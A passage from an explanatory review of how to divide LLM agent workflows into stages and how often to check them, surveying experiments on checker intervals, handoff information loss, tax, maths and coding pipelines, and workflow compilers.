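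In the earlier example, the model gets 99% of steps right and each call adds a fixed cost equal to 20% of the cost of generating one step. Four steps per call is then cheapest, at 1.08 times the generation cost per step, before multiplying by the number of votes. One step per call costs 1.20 times as much as generation alone, and ten steps per call costs 1.12 times as much. If the fixed cost equaled the cost of generating one step and the model got 0.2% of steps wrong, the best choice would be about 22 steps per call.

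The extended formula shows that one step per call is not a general result, because it follows from setting the fixed cost to zero. This doesn't mean that MAKER should have made 22 moves per call. Like the original, the extended formula assumes that the model is as accurate at the end of a long answer as at the beginning, and that wrong answers don't agree with each other any more often in longer calls.

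### Learned checkers and the interval between checks

The formulas assume a checker that accepts or rejects finished work. Several experiments have varied how often a trained model scores unfinished work. These models can make mistakes, and the experiments used them to choose between alternatives, so the results address a related question but don't test the checkpoint formula.

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested different intervals between checks on maths problems. One model wrote several solutions in parallel, and a second model scored the unfinished solutions at regular intervals. The program kept the best ones and had the first model continue each of them in several ways. The paper compared the usual practice of scoring after every chunk of text (roughly a paragraph) with scoring after every two,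 three or four chunks.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest of the three writing models tested, scoring every three chunks gave about 88% accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500. Scoring every chunk took four times as much computation to reach 87.5%. Longer intervals generally did better at medium and large budgets, while scoring every chunk was safer at very small ones. But scoring every four chunks was too infrequent for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which did best with two. Llama-3.2-3B, a general model without special training in maths, did best on MATH-500 with a score after every chunk. This agrees with the checkpoint formula, since a weaker model makes more errors.

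Chen and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in computation to the model writing fewer alternatives, rather than to the checker running less often. With four continuations at each scoring point, the model writes four chunks for every one kept if the program scores every chunk, but only two if it scores every third chunk. Their experiment therefore changed both how often the checker ran and how many alternatives the model wrote.

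They also found that in more than half of cases, the score changed over two chunks by less than 1% of its range, so many of the extra scores gave the program almost no new information.

Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, reach the opposite conclusion about budgets, arguing that frequent checks do better when the budget is large or the problem is hard. But they assume in their proof that finer checking is more accurate, which is much of what an experiment would need to test. Their results on easy problems also contradict the claim. With the larger budget, checking only final answers gave 89.7% accuracy, while checking steps gave 87.4%. Step checks did better on hard problems, by 63.1% to 55.4%, but the two methods used different checkers, so the interval may not explain the difference.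 The evidence from Chen and colleagues is stronger because they changed the interval and kept the same checker.

#### Checking only doubtful actions

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested selective checking on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. A small model scores each action that a coding agent proposes, such as opening a file or editing a line. The agent goes ahead if the score is high; otherwise, it proposes alternatives and the small model picks one.

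On 202 tasks with especially variable results, the MiniMax-M2.7 agent solved 72.28% when the checker compared alternatives at only 0.47% of steps, and 67.16% when the checker did so at every step. It solved 68.48% (±3.48 points) without any checking, so neither result is clearly different from no checking. The researchers also used these tasks to choose how low a score had to be to trigger a comparison, which may make the selective method look better than it is.

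The results on all 500 tasks are more reliable:

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.47% | 1.00 | 72.60% | 1.00 |
| Best selective checker | 77.20% | 1.09 | 74.27% | 1.13 |
| Every step, small untrained checker | 76.40% | 2.26 | 72.53% | 2.03 |
| Every step, agent's own model as checker | 75.27% | 3.35 | 72.67% | 3.99 |

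The selective checker compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. Its gains of about 1.7 points are small, and the MiniMax gain is close to the normal variation between runs. The evidence against comparing alternatives at every step is much clearer, since doing so at least doubled the cost for little or no benefit. With the agent's own model as the checker, the agents finished in fewer steps, but this saved far less than the additional proposals and scores cost.

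Where checks are placed may matter more than how many there are. In an earlier experiment, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.0% of tasks when it compared alternatives every five steps, and 76.6% when it did so only in the final phase of each task, which took a fifth as many checks. The evidence is weak, because these were single runs and the difference is eight tasks out of 500.

### Why more checking can do harm

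A checker that chooses between alternatives can replace a good action with a bad one. As in the earlier self-correction example, the same checker can do net harm when 95% of the actions it reviews are good but help a lot when only half are. It is therefore more useful when it reviews only doubtful actions.

Frequent checks can also require comparisons that the checker makes poorly. Zou and colleagues trained their checker on varied actions from strong and weak models, with near-duplicates removed. In use, all the alternatives came from one model and often differed only slightly. They suggest this mismatch as one reason that checking at every step gave poor results, but they didn't test it. In another version, they told the agent that a checker would choose among its proposals and asked for varied ones. Success fell to about 70%, perhaps because the agent focused on variety and left the exploration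 phase at the wrong time.

An accept-or-reject checker carries less risk, because a false rejection only leads to another attempt. In the shop's conversion, with 5% of steps wrong, unlimited retries, and a checker that misses 20% of bad stages and rejects 10% of good ones whatever their length, more frequent checks help slightly. The whole task comes out right 79% of the time with a check after every step, 78% with a check every four steps, and 72% with one check at the end.

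That changes if the checker is worse at judging fragments. Chen and colleagues suggest that scoring incomplete reasoning adds noise. Tests have a similar problem, since the shop can't compare the sum of its order totals with the old accounts until it has converted every total. Suppose the checker misses 60% of errors after a single step but 10% of bad stages after four steps, when a whole piece of work is finished. The conversion is then correct 50% of the time with a check after every step and 88% of the time with a check after every four steps, so the longer stage is better even if checks are free.

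## What do experiments find when only the size of the stages changes?

In the best-controlled experiment so far, two or three workers completed a tax task correctly more often than one or five did. The differences were too small to show that a middle size is best. Most other comparisons change too much besides stage size to isolate its effect.

### What else changes when a team splits a task

Splitting a task usually also changes the prompts, the tools each agent can use and the amount of text the models generate. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's multi-agent research system, which beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal benchmark but used far more tokens. With more tokens, an agent can read more sources, reason for longer and try again, so a single agent given the same number might have improved as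 much.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested this on questions that require combining several facts. It gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. With Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini models, the single agent matched or beat the others unless it used its context too poorly. This is good evidence that larger budgets explain many reported gains. But several of the designs used debates or parallel roles rather than stages, and answering the questions was a much shorter task than a long workflow.

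"Fine-grained" can also describe the data that agents receive rather than the size of the stages. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (Miyazaki, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of seven agents that chose Japanese shares to buy or sell. In the coarse version, two of the agents received raw prices and company accounts. In the fine-grained version, they received indicators that a program had already calculated, such as momentum and return on equity. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, was between 0.08 and 0.26 higher in the fine-grained version for four of the five portfolio sizes.

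The division of work between the agents stayed the same, so we can learn little about stages from this result. Ordinary code took over some of the arithmetic, as in Microsoft's pipeline. All 50 runs of each version covered the same 27 months, so the significance tests account for the model's randomness but not for luck in the market. Miyazaki and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition itself may not explain the gain.

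### One tax task divided four ways

Santos tried to change only how much work each worker did. The task was to determine the value-added tax (VAT) on sales within and between European countries, in five steps:

1. Classify each item sold.
2. Decide which country's rules apply (the jurisdiction).
3. Look up the tax rate.
4. Check for exemptions.
5. Decide whether the supplier charges the tax or the customer accounts for it directly (a "reverse charge"), and calculate the amount.

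An ordinary program sent the steps to one, two, three or five workers, checked their outputs and allowed up to three retries per step. It checked the format and the required fields, and whether each decision agreed with the rule it cited. All the workers used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. For comparison, a single agent did everything without this program and could revise its whole output up to three times if the checks failed.

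Each design ran five times on 40 invented cases. A rule-based program generated both the cases and the correct answers.

| Design | Steps per worker | Cases right | Tokens per case | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 5 | 75.5% | 11,899 | 11.8 s |
| One worker | 5 | 72.0% | 11,317 | 12.1 s |
| Two workers | 2, 3 | 83.0% | 14,590 | 15.8 s |
| Three workers | 1, 1, 3 | 83.0% | 13,591 | 16.7 s |
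| Five workers | 1 each | 77.0% | 15,845 | 18.4 s |

Before seeing any results, Santos set a test for whether a middle number of workers is best. Either two or three workers had to beat both one worker and five, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero and at least a small effect size. Two workers beat one by 11 points (1 to 21) but beat five by only 6 points (−0.5 to 12.5), so two workers narrowly failed the test. Three workers also failed it. After a correction for multiple tests, even the 11-point difference was not significant. Santos estimates that a study would need about 90 cases to detect effects of this size reliably.

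Five workers, the finest split, did worse overall than two or three only because of ten cases, which is another reason for caution. In those cases, a business sold to a business in another country, and five workers got 62% right, while two got 88% and three got 92%. On the other 30 cases, five workers got 82% right, two got 81% and three got 80%. For domestic sales, one worker did best, with 96%.

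Five workers used 40% more tokens than one and took about 50% longer. Dividing tokens by accuracy gives about 15,700 tokens per correct case for one worker, 16,400 for three and 20,600 for five. Three workers therefore improved accuracy while using only slightly more tokens per correct case than one, but much of the extra token use with five was wasted.

Prompt length, the timing of the checks and the amount of work a retry repeats still changed with the number of steps per worker, so the experiment can't show which of these matters.

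### Where the errors moved

Santos also recorded the first wrong step in each failed run. Across 200 runs of each design, that step was never classification or the exemption check.

| Design | Jurisdiction | Rate | Reverse charge | All failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 30 | 0 | 19 | 49 |
| One worker | 23 | 0 | 33 | 56 |
| Two workers | 0 | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| Three workers | 7 | 10 | 17 | 34 |
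| Five workers | 6 | 1 | 39 | 46 |

Jurisdiction errors were common when one prompt covered the whole task and rare when the task was split. With five workers, most failures moved to the last step, where a worker had to combine records it hadn't produced. Santos concludes that wide stages cause errors because different rules interfere with each other, and very narrow stages cause them because information is scattered.

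That explanation fits the single agent and the five workers well, but the one-worker design less well, since more of that design's failures began at the last step than at jurisdiction. Splitting the task in two also introduced 15 failures at the rate lookup, where the wider designs had none.

The designs with two and three workers may have tied because both gave the last three steps to a worker with the same prompt. If so, the position of a boundary matters more than the number of boundaries, though a single tie is weak evidence for this.

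In the first version of the experiment, the harness didn't send the item amounts to the worker that calculated the tax. That worker received them only if an earlier worker repeated them, so the two-worker design always failed cases that needed an amount. These failures would have looked like an effect of stage size, but Santos found the mistake, corrected it and repeated the whole comparison.

### Do the extra tokens explain the gain?

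To test whether the larger token budget expland the two workers' lead, Santos gave the single agent a longer prompt with worked examples and told it to write out its reasoning. The single agent then used 13,230 tokens per case, fairly close to the two workers' 14,590. Its accuracy was 76.5%, 6.5 points lower than with two workers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16.5 points lower to 2.5 points higher. Under the rule set in advance, the token budget remains a possible explanation.

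The extra tokens raised the single agent's accuracy by only one point, and a second set of runs with the same prompt gained half a point. This is some evidence against the budget explanation. However, a longer prompt is only one way to use extra tokens, and repeated attempts might have helped more.

### Timeouts, outages and a false record

Santos then caused three kinds of failure on purpose:

- **Timeout:** the harness threw away the first call to the worker responsible for a chosen step.
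- **Outage:** the rate table failed on the first lookup in 8 of the 40 cases.
- **False record:** the harness replaced the output of one step with a wrong answer in the correct format. In one case, the false record stated that the customer owed the tax on a domestic sale and cited a rule for cross-border sales.

This table gives the share of all cases that each design got right:

| Design | No injected failure | Timeout | Outage | False record |
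|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.5% | 73.5% | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 88.0% | 70.5% | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 81.0% | 84.0% | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 77.5% | 81.0% | 31.0% |

Retries dealt with nearly all the timeouts and outages at every stage size. A single false record did far more damage, even though at least 88% of the affected runs still passed every check. The split designs lost 46 to 49 points and the one-worker design lost 32, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it is uncertain which design lost more.

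The single agent lost only about 20 points, but the comparison is unfair because the false record was added after the agent had written the rest of its answer. In the split designs, workers could use the false record in later steps.

A retry replaced the false record in about 78% of the runs with workers, but most of the final answers were still wrong. Sometimes the replacement was also wrong, and sometimes later workers had already used the false version.

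*OrchestraBench* (2026) found a similar contrast using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its measure of how far a content error spreads was 0.93 with three stages and 4.67 with seven. Tool faults didn't spread at all. A longer chain has more stages for an error to reach, so some of that increase is unavoidable.

### Why did forced restarts help the one-worker design?

The highest accuracy in the VAT study came from one worker after the harness had discarded its first call. It got 88% of cases right, 16 points (6.5 to 26.5) more than the same design in normal runs, but used 2.9 times as many tokens.

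Santos suggests that the restart led to about two extra attempts at the whole task, and that the checks selected a better result from them. Designs with smaller stages repeated less of the task and showed no improvement.

Selection can't fully explain the gain, because the normal runs went through the same checks, and more attempts under the same conditions don't make accepted outputs more accurate. The retries must have differed in some way, perhaps because the new prompts made the worker go over more of the case again. Chance may also have contributed, although a gain this large would be unusual even among the study's 15 combinations of design and failure.

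After a restart, one worker used about 33,100 tokens per case, 2.4 times as many as three workers used in normal runs. The study didn't give three workers the same larger budget for repeated attempts, so a useful next experiment would do that and compare the two designs.

### Sixteen maths problems in one call or sixteen

The chains of maths problems that Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra also show what small stages cost. This table adds the input tokens to the success rates given earlier:

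| Design | Chains entirely right | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole chain | 64 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One call per problem, with the full history | 65 of 70 | 35,124 |
| One call per problem, with only the answers needed and a check by the same model | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

The checked design used about two and a half times as many input tokens as the single call and got six more chains right. By an exact test on the paired results, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But the prompts, the number of calls and the checking all changed together, so any of them could have contributed to it.

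The design with the full history got only one more chain right than the single call, so separate calls alone helped little. Most of the gain probably came from the shorter prompts, the checks or both.

Small stages might be unnecessary if a harness can reliably check a finished chain. GPT-6 Astra got 91% of chains entirely right in one call, so restarting after each failure would take an average of about 1,430 input tokens per correct chain, not counting the check. The stepwise design used more than twice as many. This estimate assumes that a restart is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which may be optimistic for the six chains that failed. It also leaves out output tokens, which include the model's reasoning and could change the comparison.

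### When more pieces stop helping

Santos cites a 2024 paper, *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, in which Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found that accuracy with voting could rise and then fall as the number of calls increased.

A mixture of easy and hard questions can produce this pattern. Suppose 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions are easy, and a model answers each of them correctly four times out of five. The rest are hard, and it answers each of those correctly only two times out of five. One call gets 64% of the questions right on average. A majority vote of nine calls gets 69%, because voting helps on the easy questions more than it hurts on the hard ones. A vote of 101 calls gets only 61%, because the majority is then almost always wrong on the hard questions. This example changes the number of votes, and changing the size of stages could have a different effect.

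Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *When to Use Subagents*. Their system starts extra agents when it finds a part of the task it can separate from the rest. They varied the maximum number of agents and kept the method and the model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same. One of the two benchmarks, AgentIF-OneDay, consists of everyday tasks with detailed instructions, and the other consists of research reports.

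| Maximum agents | Everyday tasks, score | Input tokens | Research reports, score | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5 | 165 million | 51.2 | 2,578 million |
| 3 | 69.3 | 172 million | 55.0 | 2,694 million |
| 4 | 71.8 | 185 million | 55.2 | 2,745 million |
| 5 | 67.3 | 239 million | 52.9 | 3,913 million |
| 6 | 64.0 | 352 million | 53.7 | 6,312 million |

On the everyday tasks, raising the limit from four agents to six nearly doubled the input tokens and lowered the score by about eight points. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because the tasks had an average of 2.8 natural dividing points, enough for three or four parts. The peak on research reports is less convincing because the scores differ by only a few points and have no margins of error.

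On coding tasks, splitting the work mostly lowered performance. A single DeepSeek agent solved 76.7% of the command-line tasks in Terminal Bench, while three general multi-agent systems solved 67.5% to 71.5%. The single agent also beat these systems at writing whole code repositories. Yuan and colleagues' system, which splits work more selectively, did about as well as the single agent on both kinds of task. The results with GPT-5.6 Luna were much the same. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that most steps in a coding task depend on many earlier ones.

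Recombining the parts can also introduce errors. In *ARIES*, Gimenes, Cao and colleagues (2025) had one copy of Llama 3.1 405B decide when to split a list of numbers, sort the parts and merge them, while another copy carried out those steps. The table gives the average error, so lower is better. The fixed schedules split and merged the list in a set order, with three different settings.

| Length of list | One prompt | Three fixed schedules | Model decides |
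|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.28 to 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 5.07 | 2.22 to 3.46 | 9.15 |
| 128 | 12.75 | 12.65 to 18.65 | 32.74 |

Longer lists needed more levels of splitting, and most of the deciding model's errors on them came from merging. But list length and depth rose together, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline was due to depth. At 64 numbers, all three fixed schedules still beat the single prompt, so the failure came from letting the model direct the splitting rather than from splitting itself.

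Better planning may help with this. *LAGO* (2026) describes a planning model trained to produce smaller subtasks that are easier to verify. The training improved results even though the model carrying out the work stayed the same. However, some tasks that had succeeded before the training failed after it, so the finer plans were not always better.

### Do stronger models need fewer stages?

A model that makes fewer errors can go further between checks, as the square-root rule predicts. Several experiments suggest that it also gains less from splitting the work. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) compared single agents with multi-agent systems at three levels of model strength. When agents could pass on everything that mattered in a short message, splitting helped at all three levels, but it usually helped stronger models less. When the messages lost information, splitting sometimes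 helped weak models and harmed strong ones. The stronger models could use the full context well enough that losing part of it hurt them more than a shorter prompt helped.

The ARIES results fit this pattern. On lists of 32 numbers, the best fixed schedule cut the average error of Llama 3.1 70B from 2.2 to 0.73, a larger improvement than the 405B model showed. For the 405B model, two of the three fixed schedules were worse than a single prompt. But deciding how to split the task required more ability. When the 70B model made those decisions, its error was 1.29, worse than with any fixed schedule.

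In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, selective splitting raised scores on everyday tasks by 18.2 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by 12.1 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, the stronger of the two as a single agent. The smaller gain is still a large improvement for a capable model.

Very small models can gain the most from smaller questions. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), smaller questions raised the accuracy of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 5% to 91% on one kind of task, from 9% to 86% on another and from 0% to 85% on a third, with no extra training. Before the change, 51 of the model's 88 outputs contained no readable instruction, so a large part of the improvement came from getting a usable answer. A full run also took 11 seconds instead of 92, despite having more calls, because the average answer shrank from 1,385 tokens to 26.

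With the smaller questions, accuracy on four of the five tasks hardly depended on the strength of the model. The fifth task, naming an unlabelled shape from a description, couldn't be divided, and accuracy on it ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for the strongest. Splitting a task can therefore make up for a weak model when the difficulty is doing many things at once, but not when a single step is too hard.

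*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* gives a possible reason why an LLM's strength matters. In its mathematical model, splitting a long enough task works better than using one agent if the total loss of accuracy that shorter prompts could avoid is greater than the loss from a handoff. Otherwise, one agent always does at least as well. An LLM that stays accurate in long prompts might therefore never benefit from splitting. But a stronger LLM may also write better handoffs, which would reduce the handoff loss.

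None of these experiments varied both stage size and model strength while keeping the checker the same. Santos notes that a stronger model might get nearly every VAT case right, leaving little difference between the designs, and that the designs might rank differently with a weaker model. GPT-6 Astra's results on the maths chains suggest that even a frontier model can benefit from a checked, stepwise design.

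People also tend to give stronger models longer jobs. Suppose the shop replaces its model with one that gets 99.5% of steps right instead of 95%. The chance of completing the 20-step conversion in one unchecked run rises from 36% to 90%, so small stages can improve the result much less, and the job needs fewer of them. If the shop then uses the new model for a 200-step conversion, the chance falls back to 37%, and this longer job may need as many stages as the 20-step one did with the old model.

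## How do designers decide where one stage ends and the next begins?

Designers usually end a stage where a strict check takes little time or compute, the next stage needs little information, and a failure wouldn't require redoing much work. Dependencies also limit the choice, because a step can't run before the steps that produce its inputs. These criteria come mainly from engineering practice, though experiments support parts of them, especially the need to avoid losing information between stages.

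### When two criteria conflict

In the shop's conversion, the end of step 7 looks like an ideal boundary. As soon as the model has converted every order total to cents, a test can compare their sum with the old accounts, which costs almost nothing and catches most mistakes. But look at what crosses the boundary:

```
old record         total "1.250,00"     date "03/04/2025"
output of step 7   total_cents 125000   date "03/04/2025"
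```

The comma before the cents suggests that the order came from continental Europe, where people write the day first, so the date is probably 3 April. Step 7 removes that clue. If step 8 receives only the accepted output, the model has to guess the date, even though step 7 worked correctly and passed its check.

A strict check is therefore a reason to end the stage after step 7, but the information step 8 needs is a reason to keep the two steps together. The shop could also keep the boundary and pass the old record along with the accepted output. This makes the prompt longer but is probably the better choice here because one order is short.

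### What gets lost between stages

Liu and colleagues tested how much a model benefits from seeing earlier work. They gave four DeepSeek models the second of two maths problems. On average, the models solved it 36.2% of the time with nothing from the first problem, 57.2% with its answer, and 58.3% with its answer and reasoning.

The experiment is weak evidence that a handoff can pass on the answer and lose most of the other context. The two problems were unrelated, so the first answer didn't help solve the second. The prompts also gave different instructions, which may explain the 21-point gain.

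*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) uses a better design and reports accuracy losses of up to 40 points at the interfaces between stages. In its pipelines, each call after the first receives only the previous call's output. The researchers could therefore isolate the effect of missing information by adding the original problem to a stage's input and leaving its instructions unchanged. They also varied whether a stage had to pass on only the question and the quantities in the problem, or every relationship between the quantities as well. A correct list of quantities can still omit a relationship, such as one quantity being twice another.

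Restrictions can also get lost in handoffs. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), one agent had to tell the next what was blocking the work, such as a missing approval. The restriction survived in all 120 trials when the harness passed the state directly, but in only 65.8% when the handoff mentioned a plan or deadline first. Putting a restriction in a fixed field, which ordinary code can copy and check, is safer than relying on a model to repeat it in prose.

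Long chains can also lose information if each stage summarises the previous summary, because a later stage can't recover what an earlier summary left out. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes this design as common. If the harness keeps the original record, each stage can summarise that instead, though it then has more to read. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) points out that information can also disappear before a handoff, for example when a harness shortens a tool's result or drops older turns.

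A poor handoff can create extra work for the next stage without making it fail. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studied coding agents that took over interrupted tasks. Agents that received a full record of the earlier work along with the code needed 57–59% fewer actions than agents that received only the code, and agents that received notes needed 20–46% fewer. The share of tasks they solved improved less. A team that measures only success could therefore miss much of the extra work caused by a bad boundary.

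### Checking before expensive work

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Gated ML Pipeline Synthesis with Expert-Grounded Self-Evolving Skills*, describe EvoML, a system that builds machine-learning models, mainly for medical images. It groups nine smaller jobs into four stages:

| Stage | Work | What the next stage needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the task | Convert the data to a standard format and calculate summary statistics | Formatted data and statistics |
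| Planning | Choose the model's configuration and preprocess the images | A plan and preprocessed images |
| Training | Tune the settings and train the model | Final settings and a trained model |
| Finishing | Evaluate the model and package the code | Nothing further |

Within a stage, the agent that does the work first makes sure that each script runs. A second agent then applies three kinds of check to the whole stage. Structural checks confirm that the right files exist in the right formats, and execution checks confirm that every process finished properly. Both use ordinary code. Semantic checks use a language model to judge whether the output makes sense for the task by comparing it with a reference document.

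In one run, the planning scripts finished without errors and produced the expected files. But the scripts had normalised CT scans with z-scores, which suit MRI scans, instead of clipping extreme values. Only the semantic check caught this. The harness returned the reason for the rejection, and the agent corrected the planning stage before training began.

The point just before training is a sensible place for a boundary because training takes a lot of computation. EvoML trains each model five times on different parts of the data, so a mistake in the images would waste all five runs. The trained models might also work well enough to hide the mistake.

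Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested what the checks contributed by removing them, along with the retries they trigger. The quality score fell from 0.92 to 0.74 on one set of abdominal scans and from 0.95 to 0.71 on an MRI reconstruction task. It hardly changed on the easiest dataset. This is good evidence for checking and retrying, but the researchers didn't try different stage boundaries. They also say the design rules out the spread of errors, which is true only of errors that the checks detect.

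### AutoMOOSE and the undivided agent

Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *AutoMOOSE*, describe a system that simulates how the internal structure of metals changes, such as the growth of crystal grains in copper. Its stages follow the life of a simulation:

1. One agent turns the user's request into a structured plan. The harness raises an error if the reply isn't valid JSON.
2. A second agent writes the input file in six parts, and a syntax check follows.
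3. A third agent runs the simulation.
4. A fourth agent checks whether the run finished.
5. A fifth agent extracts the measurements.
6. A sixth agent, called the Skeptic, tests the results against physical laws. For example, the number of grains should never rise as they grow.

Dependencies determine the order of the six parts of the input file. The system has to set the number of variables that represent grains before it writes the equations that use them. It also checks early that the simulation's grid is fine enough to represent the boundaries between grains. One simulation took more than six hours, so such an error is worth catching before the run starts.

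The later checks catch different errors. On 25 test tasks, all the input files were valid, so a workflow that checked only those files would have accepted all 25. But only 19 simulations finished and showed the grains growing, and 15 of those passed all the physics tests.

Manna and colleagues also compared AutoMOOSE with single models that received the whole task at once. AutoMOOSE produced a valid input file for all eight tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged five valid files, ranging from three to seven across runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.3.

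AutoMOOSE's score is weaker evidence for dividing the work than it appears, because it came from a plugin, ordinary code that always produces the same file from the same settings. The comparison mainly shows that code is more reliable than a model at filling in a known format. Manna and colleagues note that the test covers only the validity of the input, the one stage that both designs attempted, and they don't claim that several agents are generally better than one.

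### Good stages with weak checks

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used a five-stage workflow to rewrite ten Linux programs with Claude Opus 4.8. The agents wrote a checklist of features and a set of tests from each program's manual, designed the program, wrote the code, compared it with the manual, and looked for security problems. An agent with no memory of the coding did the comparison. It could accept the program, send it back, or ask a person about an ambiguity in the manual. Each security repair went through the comparison again in case it had broken something.

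These are reasonable boundaries, but the checks missed a lot. The new version of make, a program that builds other software, passed all the tests the agents had written and went through more than 20 rounds of comparison with the manual, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues found the missing features by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and adding them took about another week.

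The agents had written both the tests and the program from the same manual, so a feature they misunderstood could be wrong in both. Some tests were also too shallow. In another program, eleven options had no effect, partly because the tests checked only that the program accepted an option. A realistic test at the end helped, but adding more stages might not have.

### Splitting only after a failure

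A harness can also choose the boundaries while it runs. An early example is ADaPT, which Prasad and colleagues introduced in 2023. A model first tries the whole task. If it fails, a planner splits the task into smaller ones, then splits any of those that fail.

This is useful when a task contains a few hard steps and nobody knows where they are. Suppose a 20-step task has four stages of five steps. One step fails 80% of the time, and the others never fail. A perfect check costs as much as one step. The average cost, counting both steps and checks, is:

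| Method | Cost of the three easy stages | Cost of the hard stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retry the whole stage | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Check every step from the start | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Split a stage only after it fails | 18 | 20.4 | 38.4 |

The third method saves 20% because it adds extra checks only where the model needs them. If errors were spread evenly, it would save less or even increase the total. It also needs a reliable sign of failure. ADaPT relied on the model's own judgement of whether it had succeeded, so an error the model missed would not lead to a split.

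Later systems also add structure only where it is needed. Liu and colleagues cite Chain-in-Tree, a 2026 search method that works through routine steps in sequence and explores alternatives only at difficult ones.

### Splitting by constraints

*An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical measure of how tightly the parts of a task depend on each other. Its method, ACONIC, first describes the task as a set of variables and constraints.

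For example, Alice needs to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Bob is free only in the afternoon, while Charlie is free in the morning or the afternoon. An agent that schedules Charlie first could put him in the afternoon and leave no time for Bob. The two meetings can be separate subtasks, but both have to use the same information about when Alice is busy.

ACONIC draws a graph that connects any two variables that share a constraint. It then divides the variables into overlapping groups, so that every constraint fits inside at least one group, and makes the largest group as small as possible. The treewidth of the graph is the size of that largest group minus one. If 20 variables form a chain in which each affects only the next, the largest group has two variables, so the treewidth is 1 and the task splits easily. If every variable affects every other, the only possible group contains all 20,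 so the treewidth is 19 and the task can't be split.

On logic puzzles written as stories, ACONIC raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 49.3% to 58.1% and Llama 3 70B's from 21.5% to 36.5%. The baseline gave the model every condition at once, while ACONIC gave it only the group that contained a broken condition. This was the only difference, so the result is good evidence that giving a model a well-chosen subset of the conditions can help. On database queries, ACONIC's accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 50.7% for a method called Tree of Thoughts, but ACONIC also had an extra agent that fixed minor errors.

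Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary programs could solve these puzzles and work out how to connect the database tables. Many practical tasks are too vague for a complete list of constraints, but a team can still apply the idea by listing which steps use the same information and avoiding stage boundaries between them.

### Compiling written instructions into stages

Many companies already have written procedures. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTIC, which turns such a procedure into a workflow. Each step declares which stored results it reads and which it produces, and the harness checks a result before starting the next step.

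ARTIC finds overloaded steps by analysing the workflow before it runs. For each step, it estimates the number of branches, the amount of text the model has to handle, and how much information must survive if the harness shortens the context partway through, measured as the total size of the results that later steps still need. It also penalises the total size of all stored results, which discourages unnecessary splitting.

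One step in a hospital procedure offered patients complex care if they had a high risk score or had recently needed urgent treatment. A model could misread this as requiring both. The step also included calculating the score and deciding who qualified for a different programme. ARTIC split the step into three and gave each one only the information it needed.

The compiler can also make mistakes, so it tests the new workflow with trial runs. A language model invents cases and works through each one twice, once with the original procedure and once with the new workflow. In one case, the results differed because the new workflow checked only that a referral existed, while the original also required it to come from a qualified source.

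Across 11 kinds of procedure, ARTIC raised the average success rate from 62% to 85% with GLM-4.7-Flash, from 46% to 82% with GPT-OSS-120B, and from 60% to 85% with Qwen3-235B. But the new workflows also had more checks and retries, so not all of the gain came from splitting. The next table is more informative because it shows how GLM-4.7-Flash performed on the hospital procedure when Xu and colleagues removed parts of the compiler.

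| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full compiler | 88% |
| No trial runs | 80% |
| No trial runs or other accuracy checks | 72% |
| No trial runs or splitting of overloaded steps | 48% |
| None of these | 0% |

Without trial runs, removing the splitting lowered the score by 32 points to 48%, the same as the original written instructions. This is some of the most direct evidence for splitting overloaded steps. But the test had only 25 cases, so the 8-point drop from removing the trial runs is a difference of two cases.

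The compiled workflow sometimes did worse than the written instructions. On warehouse inspections, Qwen3-235B succeeded 80% of the time with the instructions and 50% with the workflow. A team therefore needs to compare the two before replacing the instructions.

### A procedure for choosing stages

A team could combine these methods as follows. No experiment has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts varies.

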